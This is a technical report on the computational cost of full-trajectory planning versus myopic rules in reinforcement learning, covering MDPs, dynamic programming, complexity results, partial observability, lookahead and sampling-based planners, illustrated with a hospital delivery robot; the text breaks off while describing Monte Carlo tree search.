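# The computational cost of planning over whole trajectories and of myopic decision rules in reinforcement learning agents

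## What it means to plan over a trajectory or to act myopically

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can choose a series of actions to collect as much reward as possible. The agent can plan over trajectories, comparing whole courses of action up to some point in the future and starting on the best one, or it can act myopically, using a rule that considers only the next step. Planning can take far more computation because the possible futures multiply with every further step, but a myopic rule can lead the agent into a situation it should have avoided. The choice also matters for ethics, because many moral requirements concern what an agent does over time, and checking actions one at a time can miss violations of them.

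### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of such choices is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the 1950s. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe its four parts: a set of states, the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; and a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives the immediate gain from that action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

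The running example is an invented hospital delivery robot. It has 5 actions (move in one of four directions, or wait), each with 2 possible outcomes. For instance, the robot may get where it was going, or someone may step into the corridor and block it. Its model has 10,000 states, each of which combines a position on the ward with facts such as what the robot is carrying and which deliveries remain. The robot takes 20 steps into account and has 0.1 seconds to compute each decision, though a step itself, such as crossing a stretch of corridor, may last much longer.

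A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, or path: a sequence of states, actions and rewards

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H).$$

Each of the robot's actions can turn out in two ways, so one policy can produce many trajectories, each with its own probability. Without chance, a course of action can be a fixed list of moves. The robot's plan must also specify what to do if someone blocks the corridor, so comparing courses of action means comparing policies.

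The return is the total reward from step $t$ onwards, usually with less weight on later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends (provided $\gamma < 1$ and the rewards are bounded), and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a lifetime of about 20 steps. The horizon $H$ is the number of future steps the agent considers. With a fixed horizon like the robot's, the sum is finite even without discounting, so $\gamma$ can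 be 1.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The Q-function does the same for a state together with a first action, after which the agent follows the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a].$$

Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the values under the best possible policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

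$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In words, the best an agent can expect from a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes. With a finite horizon, the value also depends on how many steps remain. If $h$ steps remain, the equation becomes

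$$V^*_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{h-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V^*_0(s) = 0.$$

The best action can therefore change as the end approaches. A robot with one step left gains nothing by setting off for the pharmacy.

Dynamic programming solves these equations backwards from the last step. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as a way of turning the choice of a long-term policy into a series of single-step choices, each of which accounts for the value of what comes later. An agent that looks only one step ahead is therefore not necessarily myopic. With $V^*$ in memory, the robot can act optimally by comparing five numbers, one per action, because those numbers include the value of future rewards. The comparison takes little computation, but $V^*$ has to be computed beforehand.

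### Three rules that go by the name "myopic"

Researchers use "myopic" for at least three different rules, and claims about how much computation myopic agents need or how well they perform often depend on which rule the agents follow.

In the narrowest sense, a myopic agent maximises immediate reward and ignores later reward. Murphy's overview uses the word this way for an agent with $\gamma = 0$. *From Freshness to Effectiveness* (2025), a study of remote control with delayed observations, also uses it this way, for a policy that picks the action with the lowest one-step cost based on the latest observation, which may be out of date. Nashed and colleagues use the term similarly for systems that treat each decision separately. They give the example of a power plant that sets prices and sometimes has to cut off neighbourhoods. Today's price changes tomorrow's demand, so a classifier that handles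 one case at a time is unsuitable.

A second rule simulates one step and then adds an estimate $\tilde V$ of the value of the state reached:

$$a = \arg\max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V(s') \Big].$$

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the one-step lookahead policy (he minimises costs rather than maximising rewards, which is equivalent). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same definition and allows $\tilde V$ to be any estimate, even one that is not the true value of any policy. The rule is optimal if $\tilde V$ equals $V^*$, and it reduces to the first rule if $\tilde V$ is zero everywhere.

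Some authors make that collapse part of the definition. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models a person deciding whether to inspect one more search result, and uses "one-step look-ahead" and "myopic" as synonyms for a user who acts as if the next inspection were the last. The paper proves that the myopic stopping threshold never exceeds the optimal one, so this user may stop too early but never too late.

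The third usage covers any plan with a short fixed horizon. *Percolation Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a "k-myopic" strategy as one that depends only on the next $k$ payoffs. In one of the paper's processes, a 4-myopic strategy is optimal for every value of the parameter $p$ of the payoff distribution. In another, a 2-myopic strategy is optimal for $p$ up to about 0.261, and no myopic strategy is optimal above that. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), which deals with the automated choice of experiments, studies selection rules that look $d$ steps ahead. It notes that for any fixed $d$, an adversary can require a chain of preparatory steps that is one step longer. Its definition excludes planners that add a separate long-horizon value term, so the result does not apply to one-step lookahead with a good $\tilde V$. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025), which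 covers choosing which measurements to acquire before making a prediction, treats myopia as a matter of degree, with one-step truncation at the most myopic end of the scale and the full optimal value at the other.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the robot is at a junction. Moving left takes it to a bedside, where it delivers a blanket for a reward of 1. Moving right earns nothing at first but takes it past the pharmacy and, on the fourth step, to a patient who needs medicine, for a reward of 10. The robot has time for only one errand. This example ignores chance and discounting. The rest of the report uses the terms as the table defines them.

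| Term | What the agent computes at the moment of decision | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic rule | The immediate reward, or immediate permissibility, of each action | Blanket |
| One-step lookahead | The immediate reward plus a value estimate for the state one step on | Medicine if the estimate is good, blanket if it is zero everywhere |
| Short-horizon planning | The best course of action over a few steps, with or without a value estimate at the end | Without an estimate: blanket with three steps, medicine with four |
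| Full-trajectory planning | A comparison of courses of action over the whole horizon | Medicine |

In some tasks, planning ahead makes almost no difference. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) examines agents that use tools and must decide when to stop gathering information. In one simulated task with high time pressure, the paper weighted the value of continuing for one more step at 0 (the myopic rule), 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Over 200 random seeds, all four settings produced practically the same results, because after each laboratory query the best further action had no positive expected net benefit, so the extra term was always zero. The paper leaves less urgent settings to future work. Since the tie came from the task, I would not expect it to carry over to a ward where the medicine is four steps away.

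Planners also differ in how long they stick to a plan. A receding-horizon planner works out several steps, carries out only the first, and then plans again from its new state. Bertsekas describes this as the most common design in model predictive control, which steers machines by repeated short-term optimisation. The fixed-horizon planner in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) instead commits to a sequence of actions within each block of steps. Receding-horizon planning suits the robot better, since a blocked corridor can spoil the rest of a plan at any moment.

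An agent can also combine planning with value estimates. Powell's *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) describes hybrids that plan $H$ periods ahead and use a value estimate for what comes after, which can make a shorter search sufficient. In an early robotics example, *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), the horizon is adjustable. The robot plans all the way to its goal and ignores the learned values when the horizon is infinite, and relies on them entirely when it is zero.

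### Rules about single actions and rules about whole paths

Besides pursuing reward, the robot must follow ethical rules, and we consider two here. The first is that it must not enter an isolation room. If the robot is at the door of such a room and considers going in, the current state and action are enough to show that this would break the rule. This is a per-action constraint, so even a myopic decision rule can enforce it.

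The second is that the robot must not keep any patient waiting twice. Two trajectories can end with the robot in the same place, with the same load and the same deliveries left to make, even though the patient in bed 4 has waited once in the first and not at all in the second. The 10,000 states do not record this difference. This is a path-level constraint, because whether the robot keeps it depends on a whole trajectory, or on the set of trajectories still possible.

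Part of the problem is that the robot's state lacks information about the past. The standard remedy, called state augmentation, is to add that information. Powell defines the state as everything from the past needed to compute the rewards, constraints and transitions from now on. If an electricity price depends on the last three prices, all three belong in the state. Likewise, the robot's state should include who has already waited. But the rule also depends on what happens later, which a record of the past doesn't cover. Going to bed 7 first may break no rule at that step and still make a second wait for bed 4 unavoidable.

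### Units of cost

Researchers measure computational cost in several units. A model call is one query to a model of the environment, in which the planner supplies a state and an action and gets back either a next state or a list of possible next states with their probabilities. Arithmetic operations are additions, multiplications and comparisons. Wall-clock time is the real time that elapses during the computation. For language models, the usual unit is the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes.

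Theorists prefer to count operations because the count doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of finding the best salad that can be made from $n$ ingredients by trying every combination. A computer from the 1960s and a modern one must both go through $2^n - 1$ salads, although the modern one is much faster. For a robot that must act within seconds, an operation count is useful only together with the speed of its hardware. A count of model calls doesn't determine the running time either, because one call may be a table lookup or a slow physical simulation, and running many calls in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the work.

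It also matters when the agent does its computation. Online computation happens when the agent chooses an action, and offline computation happens before deployment. Bertsekas illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Long offline training gave it a neural network that evaluates positions and can propose a move almost instantly. These moves are too inaccurate to play directly, so AlphaZero also searches many moves ahead online.

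*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between decision-time planning, which uses a model to improve the current action, and background planning, which uses it to improve the agent while the agent is not interacting with the real environment. The two distinctions are not quite the same, because an agent can do background planning between shifts, long after deployment. The robot's 0.1-second limit applies only to what it computes online. The hospital could let a computer run all night to fill in a table of values, but the table might be wrong once the ward changes. Decision-time planning adapts faster if the model is accurate.

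### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size $n$ of the input. The classes below contain decision problems, meaning questions with a yes-or-no answer.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, as when a proposed route shows that some route visits all the required rooms within a given distance.
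- co-NP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof, as when a single offending path shows that a plan does not always keep a rule.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $p$ is some polynomial.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution.

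Small changes to a planning problem can move it from one complexity class to another. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) collects several cases. Finding an optimal policy for an MDP with discounted rewards is P-complete, while planning over a finite horizon when the agent cannot fully observe the state is PSPACE-complete. The paper also proves that when an agent learns in advance which states its next $\ell$ actions would actually lead to, optimal planning takes polynomial time for $\ell = 1$ and is NP-hard for $\ell \geq 2$. This look-ahead gives the agent true information about the future, whereas the one-step lookahead in the table above relies on the agent's own model.

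Planning in a fully observable MDP over a finite horizon is known to be EXPTIME-hard when the horizon is written in binary, as is standard in complexity theory. A horizon of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write, so the number of steps an algorithm must go through one by one grows exponentially with the number of digits. This growth is not a problem when the horizon is only 20 steps.

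All these classes describe worst cases. A hardness result implies that no exact algorithm is fast on every input (for NP-hardness, assuming P differs from NP), but the hard inputs may look nothing like real problems, such as those in a hospital ward. Pla and colleagues note that value iteration and policy iteration, the two standard ways to solve an MDP, work efficiently in practice although neither has a polynomial-time guarantee. Stenseke adds that best-case and average-case analyses are also possible, and that many problems without a fast exact solution have a fast approximate one. A class also describes how the required computation grows across a whole family of problems, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether one robot with 10,000 states can decide within 0.1 seconds.

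## The cost of evaluating every path exactly

The most direct way to plan over a whole trajectory is to list every course of action up to the horizon, calculate the reward from each, and start on the best. The hospital robot can easily do this for one step but not for twenty.

### Counting the paths

Leave chance aside at first. An agent with $A$ actions has $A$ possible first moves, $A^2$ sequences of two moves and $A^H$ sequences of $H$ moves. If each action can turn out in $b$ ways, every further step multiplies the number of paths by $A \times b$, and the total is

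$$(A \times b)^H.$$

The robot has $A = 5$ and $b = 2$, so looking one step ahead takes 10 evaluations. Over 20 steps it has $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, action sequences. At a million evaluations a second, it would need about three years to try them all. If we also count the random outcomes, there are $10^{20}$ paths, which would take about three million years.

Faster hardware helps little. At a million evaluations a second, the robot can evaluate 100,000 paths in its 0.1 seconds, which is enough to plan 5 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast would let it plan 8 steps ahead.

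There are even more plans than paths. A plan that covers every turn of events must specify an action for each possible series of outcomes so far, which makes $2^{20}-1$ decisions, or about a million. With five options for each decision, the number of such plans has about 733,000 digits. The planner can find the best plan exactly without comparing them one by one. It starts at the ends of the paths and works back to the present, averaging over chance outcomes and taking the best action at each of the robot's decisions. But it still has to visit all $10^{20}$ paths.

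An agent that learns by trial and error also faces exponential growth in the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) study how many steps of experience an agent needs in a deterministic environment to have an even chance of finding the best policy. They prove that some algorithm needs at most $H \lceil A^H/2 \rceil$ steps in any such environment, and that every algorithm needs almost that many in at least one. The proof uses an environment where exactly one action sequence earns a reward, so the agent may have to try about half of all sequences. For the robot, that is roughly $10^{15}$ steps.

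However, such an environment must have an enormous number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite a bound of $S \times A \times H$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states, for R-MAX, an algorithm that explores systematically. For 10,000 states, that is only a million steps. Whether planning is feasible therefore depends heavily on how many different states the paths pass through.

### How dynamic programming shares the work

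After five steps, 100,000 paths have spread over at most 10,000 states, so many of them must have ended in the same state. For example, going left and then up may take the robot to the same state as going up and then left. The best way to continue from there is the same either way, but exhaustive search recomputes it for every path that arrives. Dynamic programming computes it once and stores the result.

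The two methods give the same answer. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, define the value of a state over $n$ steps as a sum over all paths of length $n$, with each path's reward weighted by its probability, under the policy that makes this sum largest. The Bellman recurrence from the previous section produces the same number without listing the paths. The procedure, called value iteration, runs as follows for the robot:

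1. With no steps left, every state has value 0.
2. With one step left, the planner takes each state in turn, averages over the 2 outcomes of each of the 5 actions, and stores the value of the best action. This takes 10 operations per state, or 100,000 for the whole table.
3. With two steps left, it does the same again, but adds to each outcome the value it has just stored for the state reached.
4. It repeats this until it has a table for 20 steps.

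At the junction, the robot chooses between the blanket, worth 1, and the medicine, which yields 10 on the fourth step. Suppose someone blocks the way to the right with probability 0.1 and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot gets through, the table for three remaining steps gives the next state a value of 10. If it doesn't, it is still at the junction with three steps left, too few to reach the medicine, and the table gives 1. Moving right with four steps left is therefore worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$. The planner reads both values from the table, so it doesn't have to simulate the trip to the pharmacy again.

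The total cost is

$$H \times S \times A \times b = 20 \times 10{,}000 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

operations. It grows in proportion to the horizon, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

| Horizon | Action sequences, $5^H$ | Paths with random outcomes, $10^H$ | Operations with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10 billion | 1 million |
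| 20 | about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{20}$ | 2 million |

For up to five steps, exhaustive search takes less computation than dynamic programming, because it evaluates only the futures that start from the robot's present state, while dynamic programming sweeps the whole ward. From six steps on, dynamic programming takes less.

At a million operations a second, the full calculation takes two seconds, twenty times as long as the robot has. The robot could use a faster processor, or the hospital could run the calculation offline and store the best action for each state and number of remaining steps. That table would have 200,000 entries, and the robot would read only one per decision.

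### What the saving requires

Dynamic programming works only if the rewards add up step by step. The return of a path is then the reward now plus the return of the rest, so what the robot has already earned doesn't affect what it should do next. Suppose instead that the hospital counts a shift as a success only if the robot collects at least 12 points. A robot with 11 points should take the certain reward of the blanket, while a robot in the same state with 2 points should try for the medicine, so one stored value per state is no longer enough to choose the right action.

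The state must also contain everything relevant to the future. In the example with 12 points, adding the running total to the state, which is called state augmentation, would fix the method. Keeping track of this extra information takes more computation, as it does for ethical rules about the past.

Finally, the table must be small enough to go through. This is usually the hardest condition to meet, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the robot gets ten extra deliveries. Each is either done or not done, which doubles the number of states, so the table grows from 10,000 to about 10 million entries and the calculation from 2 million to 2 billion operations. With thirty extra deliveries instead of ten, the calculation would take 68 years at a million operations a second. With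 46, it would take more operations than there are 20-step paths.

Variables that change by chance add even more computation because they also increase the number of outcomes. If the robot must keep track of ten doors that anyone may open or close at any time, one action can lead to as many as $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ different states instead of 2. Together with the larger table, this brings the total to about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations, or 24 days. A planner can skip states it cannot reach within the horizon, but here most combinations of open and closed doors are reachable in a single step.

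Laidlaw and colleagues tested the practical limits of exact tables by enumerating every state of 155 deterministic benchmark environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from procedurally generated games, and 33 grid worlds. The largest had over 100 million states. They had to shorten the horizon in some games to keep the table from growing too large, and horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps. For many of these environments, even the number of states had been unknown. A hospital ward described by a few dozen independent variables would have far too many states to enumerate this way.

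### What complexity theory adds

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the P-completeness mentioned earlier holds for total reward over a finite horizon and for both discounted and average reward over an infinite horizon. The result assumes that the agent always knows its state and that the input lists every state and transition. In the finite case, the horizon may be at most polynomial in the size of that list. The robot's 20 steps and 10,000 states easily meet these conditions.

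Because the planning problem is P-complete, probably no algorithm can solve it dramatically faster by using a huge number of processors. The robot's planner could update all 10,000 states at the same time, but it would still need 20 rounds, because each table depends on the one before. When actions have no random effects, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem can be solved very fast in parallel. One method finds the best two-step path between every pair of states, then joins these into four-step paths, then eight-step paths, and so on. Planning 20 steps this way takes about five rounds, though each round needs on the order of $S^3 = 10^{12}$ operations across all the processors.

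"Polynomial" here refers to the size of the explicit list. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that the same problem can be described much more concisely with state variables and rules for how actions change them. Ten lines could describe ten doors, but the list of states would have to cover all 1,024 combinations of open and closed. An algorithm that is polynomial in the length of the list can therefore be exponential in the length of the description. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) reports that for some very concise descriptions no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time.

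Writing the horizon in binary is another way to describe a problem concisely. Value iteration then takes exponential time, and for three decades nobody knew whether another method could do better. Balaji and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a given action is the best first move is EXPTIME-complete. Because P and EXPTIME are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, whether or not P equals NP.

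Value iteration only needs to keep the latest table, but it can still use a lot of memory because the numbers in the table can become extremely long. A value that halves at every step gains a binary digit each time, so after a million steps it may have a million digits. Balaji and colleagues encoded arbitrary exponential-time computations in these numbers, through a chain of intermediate problems. They also proved EXPTIME-hardness for the simpler goal of reaching a target state within $H$ steps. Very long finite horizons also matter for infinite-horizon problems with a discount factor very close to 1, because value iteration can then need a number of rounds exponential in the input size to find the optimal action.

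### When the agent cannot see its state

Suppose the robot cannot tell from its sensors whether the patient in bed 4 is asleep or has left. Its problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The robot must choose each action using its whole history of actions and sensor readings or, equivalently, its belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the 10,000 states. Two histories usually lead to different beliefs, so the paths no longer meet and dynamic programming loses its advantage. If the robot gets one of two readings after every action, it can have $10^{20}$ different histories over 20 steps, as many as there were paths before.

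Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. A planner can explore the histories one at a time and discard each one afterward, so it needs little memory, but this may take exponentially long. Offline computation helps when the robot has full observation, because it can then look its actions up in a table. But they showed that with partial observation there is most likely no way to carry out an optimal policy online in polynomial time and memory, even after unlimited precomputation.

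Some changes to the problem make it easier, though it remains hard. If the robot gets no readings, its plan is a fixed list of 20 actions. It can compute the expected reward of one list quickly by updating its belief 20 times, but there are $5^{20}$ lists, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the problem NP-complete. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* restricts the planner to policies with a short description. Finding the best of these is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete, which roughly means that one must guess a policy and then solve a hard counting problem to evaluate it.

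*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a sufficiently good policy exists, with or without discounting. Without discounting, even the corresponding approximation problems are undecidable. With discounting, a planner can still get close to the optimum by ignoring rewards far in the future, which carry little weight.

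### When the agent sees what will happen

More information can make planning harder, just as less information does. Suppose sensors along the corridors give the robot the $\ell$-step transition look-ahead that Pla and colleagues study, so it knows in advance where every sequence of up to $\ell$ actions would actually take it. Navigation systems with live traffic reports provide similar information.

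Knowing which corridors are blocked before choosing one can raise the robot's expected reward. Suppose it can choose between two corridors, each blocked half the time independently of the other, and it receives a reward of 1 for getting through. Without a forecast, its expected reward is 0.5. If it sees both corridors before choosing, it fails only when both are blocked, so its expected reward is 0.75.

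A robot that only simulates its future gets no such benefit. Merlis (2026) stresses this difference in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*. The result of a simulation depends only on the robot's model and its present state, so the table of 10,000 states already covers it. A real forecast can differ from one visit to the next. On Monday the robot may learn that the left corridor is about to be blocked, and on Tuesday, in the same state, that it will stay clear. The best action differs too, so the state must include the forecast.

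This augmented state is very large. Pla and colleagues define it as the whole tree of revealed states, with an entry for each action sequence. A one-step forecast for the robot covers 5 actions with 2 possible outcomes each, so every original state has $2^5 = 32$ possible forecasts. A two-step forecast also covers the 25 sequences of two actions, which gives up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible forecasts for each state.

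With one-step forecasts, the planner can avoid this larger table. Each forecast concerns only the next move and is used up once the robot has moved, and the next forecast is independent of it. It is therefore enough to store one value $v(s)$ for each original state, namely its value before the forecast arrives:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_p \Big[ \max_a \big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(p(a)) \big\} \Big].$$

Here $p(a)$ is the state that the forecast shows for action $a$. The agent sees the outcomes before it picks an action, so the maximum is inside the average, rather than outside it as in the ordinary Bellman equation. The number of possible forecasts can still be exponential in the number of actions, but Pla and colleagues avoid listing them. They rank all pairs of an action and a next state from best to worst, and calculate the probability that each pair is the best one in the forecast. This lets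 them solve the problem by linear programming in polynomial time.

With two-step forecasts, this method fails because successive forecasts overlap. In an example from Merlis, a state pays a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. An agent that sees two steps ahead goes there only when it knows the reward is there, so it always gets the reward when it arrives. The state is worth 1 to this agent but $p$ to one that arrives without knowing, so a single stored value is no longer enough.

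To prove that planning is NP-hard for any fixed look-ahead depth $\ell \geq 2$, Pla and colleagues construct an environment where the agent waits at a starting point while each new forecast offers it a different random set of options. Once it commits to a set, it learns each option's reward and takes the best. To decide when to stop waiting, it must compare the current set with the sets that might still come up. This is closely related to the NP-hard problem of choosing $k$ out of $n$ random variables to maximize the expected value of the largest. The theorem assumes perfect forecasts, an explicitly listed MDP whose rules don't change over time, and discounted or average reward over an infinite horizon. Because $\ell$ is fixed, an algorithm that takes $(S \times A)^\ell$ steps would count as polynomial, so the growth of the forecast tree with $\ell$ does not by itself explain the hardness.

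Exact planning is NP-hard for every fixed rational discount factor between 0 and 1. The original proof needed a factor very close to 1, and Pla and colleagues suggested that the problem might become easy below 0.5. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to all fixed rational factors in this range by giving the agent a small reward for waiting, just enough to cancel the loss from discounting.

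An agent could avoid overlapping forecasts by using up each one before it looks at the next, but this simple workaround can fail badly. Merlis constructs an environment where every such policy with a fixed block length earns at most $A^{1-\ell/2}$, while the optimal policy earns more than 1/2. With five actions and six-step forecasts, that bound is 0.04. The rewards are at the ends of a branching tree, and a fixed schedule makes the agent look either too early to see them or too late to steer towards them. Merlis therefore lets the block length depend on the state. Dynamic programming can efficiently find the best policy of this kind, although that policy may still earn less than the optimal one.

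The 2026 paper by Pla and colleagues instead approximates the optimum by planning with a random sample of possible forecasts. For any fixed $\ell$, the time this takes is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the accuracy required and $1/(1-\gamma)$, but it can still be impractically long. For the robot with two-step forecasts, $\gamma = 0.95$ and an error of at most 10 percent of the largest possible return, the formula gives a sample size of about $10^{12}$ transition tables, leaving out constants and logarithms. One round of value iteration would take around $10^{41}$ operations. In their experiment, a wind farm battery control problem with 2,100 states and 9 actions, the researchers used a sample of 8. They report substantially better performance than existing methods, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a sample that small.

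## Planning on a sample of the possible paths

When a problem has too many paths and states to list, a planner can simulate some of the possible futures and choose based on those. It needs only a simulator, a model that returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state per call. Sampling can greatly reduce the computation, but the planner may miss the best path, and most methods fast enough for a robot have no guarantee of how close their plans are to the best one.

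### Sparse sampling

A planner can find a nearly optimal action for its present state without looking at most of the other states, as Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. With $k$ actions, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. From the present state, the planner calls the simulator $C$ times for each action, which gives $kC$ next states.
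2. It does the same from each of those states, and so on down to depth $H$.
3. It gives every state at the bottom of this tree the value 0.
4. It works back up. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of its $C$ sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
5. At the top, it takes the action with the highest value.

Step 4 is the Bellman equation with a sample average in place of the exact expectation:

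$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{C} \sum_{s' \in S_a} \hat V_{h-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $S_a$ is the set of next states sampled for action $a$.

Sampling helps most when an action has many possible outcomes. In the ten-door version of the hospital ward, one action can lead to 2,048 states. An exhaustive search three steps deep would cover $(5 \times 2{,}048)^3$, or about $10^{12}$, paths and take 12 days at a million evaluations a second. Sampling $C = 10$ outcomes per action reduces the tree to $50^3 = 125{,}000$ paths, which take about an eighth of a second. In the original ward, each action has only two outcomes, so sampling saves nothing.

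Ten samples say little about the probabilities of 2,048 outcomes. But the planner only needs the average value of the outcomes, and the number of samples this takes depends on how widely the values can range, however many outcomes there are. Errors from deeper in the tree do get passed upwards, but discounting shrinks them at every level. If sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ per level and the estimates one level down are off by at most $\alpha_n$, then

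$$\alpha_{n+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_n).$$

After $H$ levels, the error is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma) + \gamma^H V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return.

Sparse sampling runs in $O((kC)^H)$ time. Unlike the running time of dynamic programming, this does not depend on the number of states, so the algorithm works even when there are infinitely many. However, it grows exponentially with the horizon $H$.

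To guarantee a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value from every state, Kearns and colleagues set

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4}, \qquad H = \Big\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}} \Big\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\Big(2H \ln \frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \ln \frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Suppose an easy problem has two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted error of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. Then $\lambda = 0.0025$, $H = 79$ and $C$ is about $5.5 \times 10^{10}$. At a million simulator calls a second, the first level of the tree alone would take 30 hours, and the whole tree has about $10^{872}$ paths. The formulas are impractical even in this easy case, so engineers choose a small $C$ and $H$ that fit the available time and give up the guarantee.

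Kearns and colleagues describe several ways to make the tree smaller. Discounting makes estimates deeper in the tree matter less, so the planner can take fewer samples there. They report that one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, which in the example is still a number with hundreds of digits. The planner can also merge nodes at the same level that represent the same state. If it can reach only $N_0$ states, the tree never grows wider than $N_0$, much as in dynamic programming. It can also use value estimates instead of zeros at the bottom of the tree.

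However, no method can avoid exponential growth in every environment. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree that has a reward at one randomly chosen leaf, the same kind of environment that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Finding that leaf takes on the order of $2^H$ simulator calls, where $H = \log_\gamma \varepsilon$ is the depth at which discounting has shrunk a reward of 1 to $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a depth of 22 and about 4 million calls, while an error of 0.01 gives a depth of 44 and more than $10^{13}$ calls. A planner can do better only if the environment has helpful structure, such as few reachable states or a short effective horizon, which the next section explains.

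### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much computation on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead builds its tree unevenly, by repeating four steps for as long as time allows:

- Selection: starting from the present state, the planner moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing an action at each node by a formula.
- Expansion: when it leaves the tree, it adds a new node.
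- Evaluation: it estimates the value of that node, either with a rollout (a simulated trajectory to the end) or with a trained value function.
- Backup: it updates the averages of all the nodes it passed through.

The best-known version, UCT, selects the action $i$ with the largest value of

$$X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{m_i}},$$

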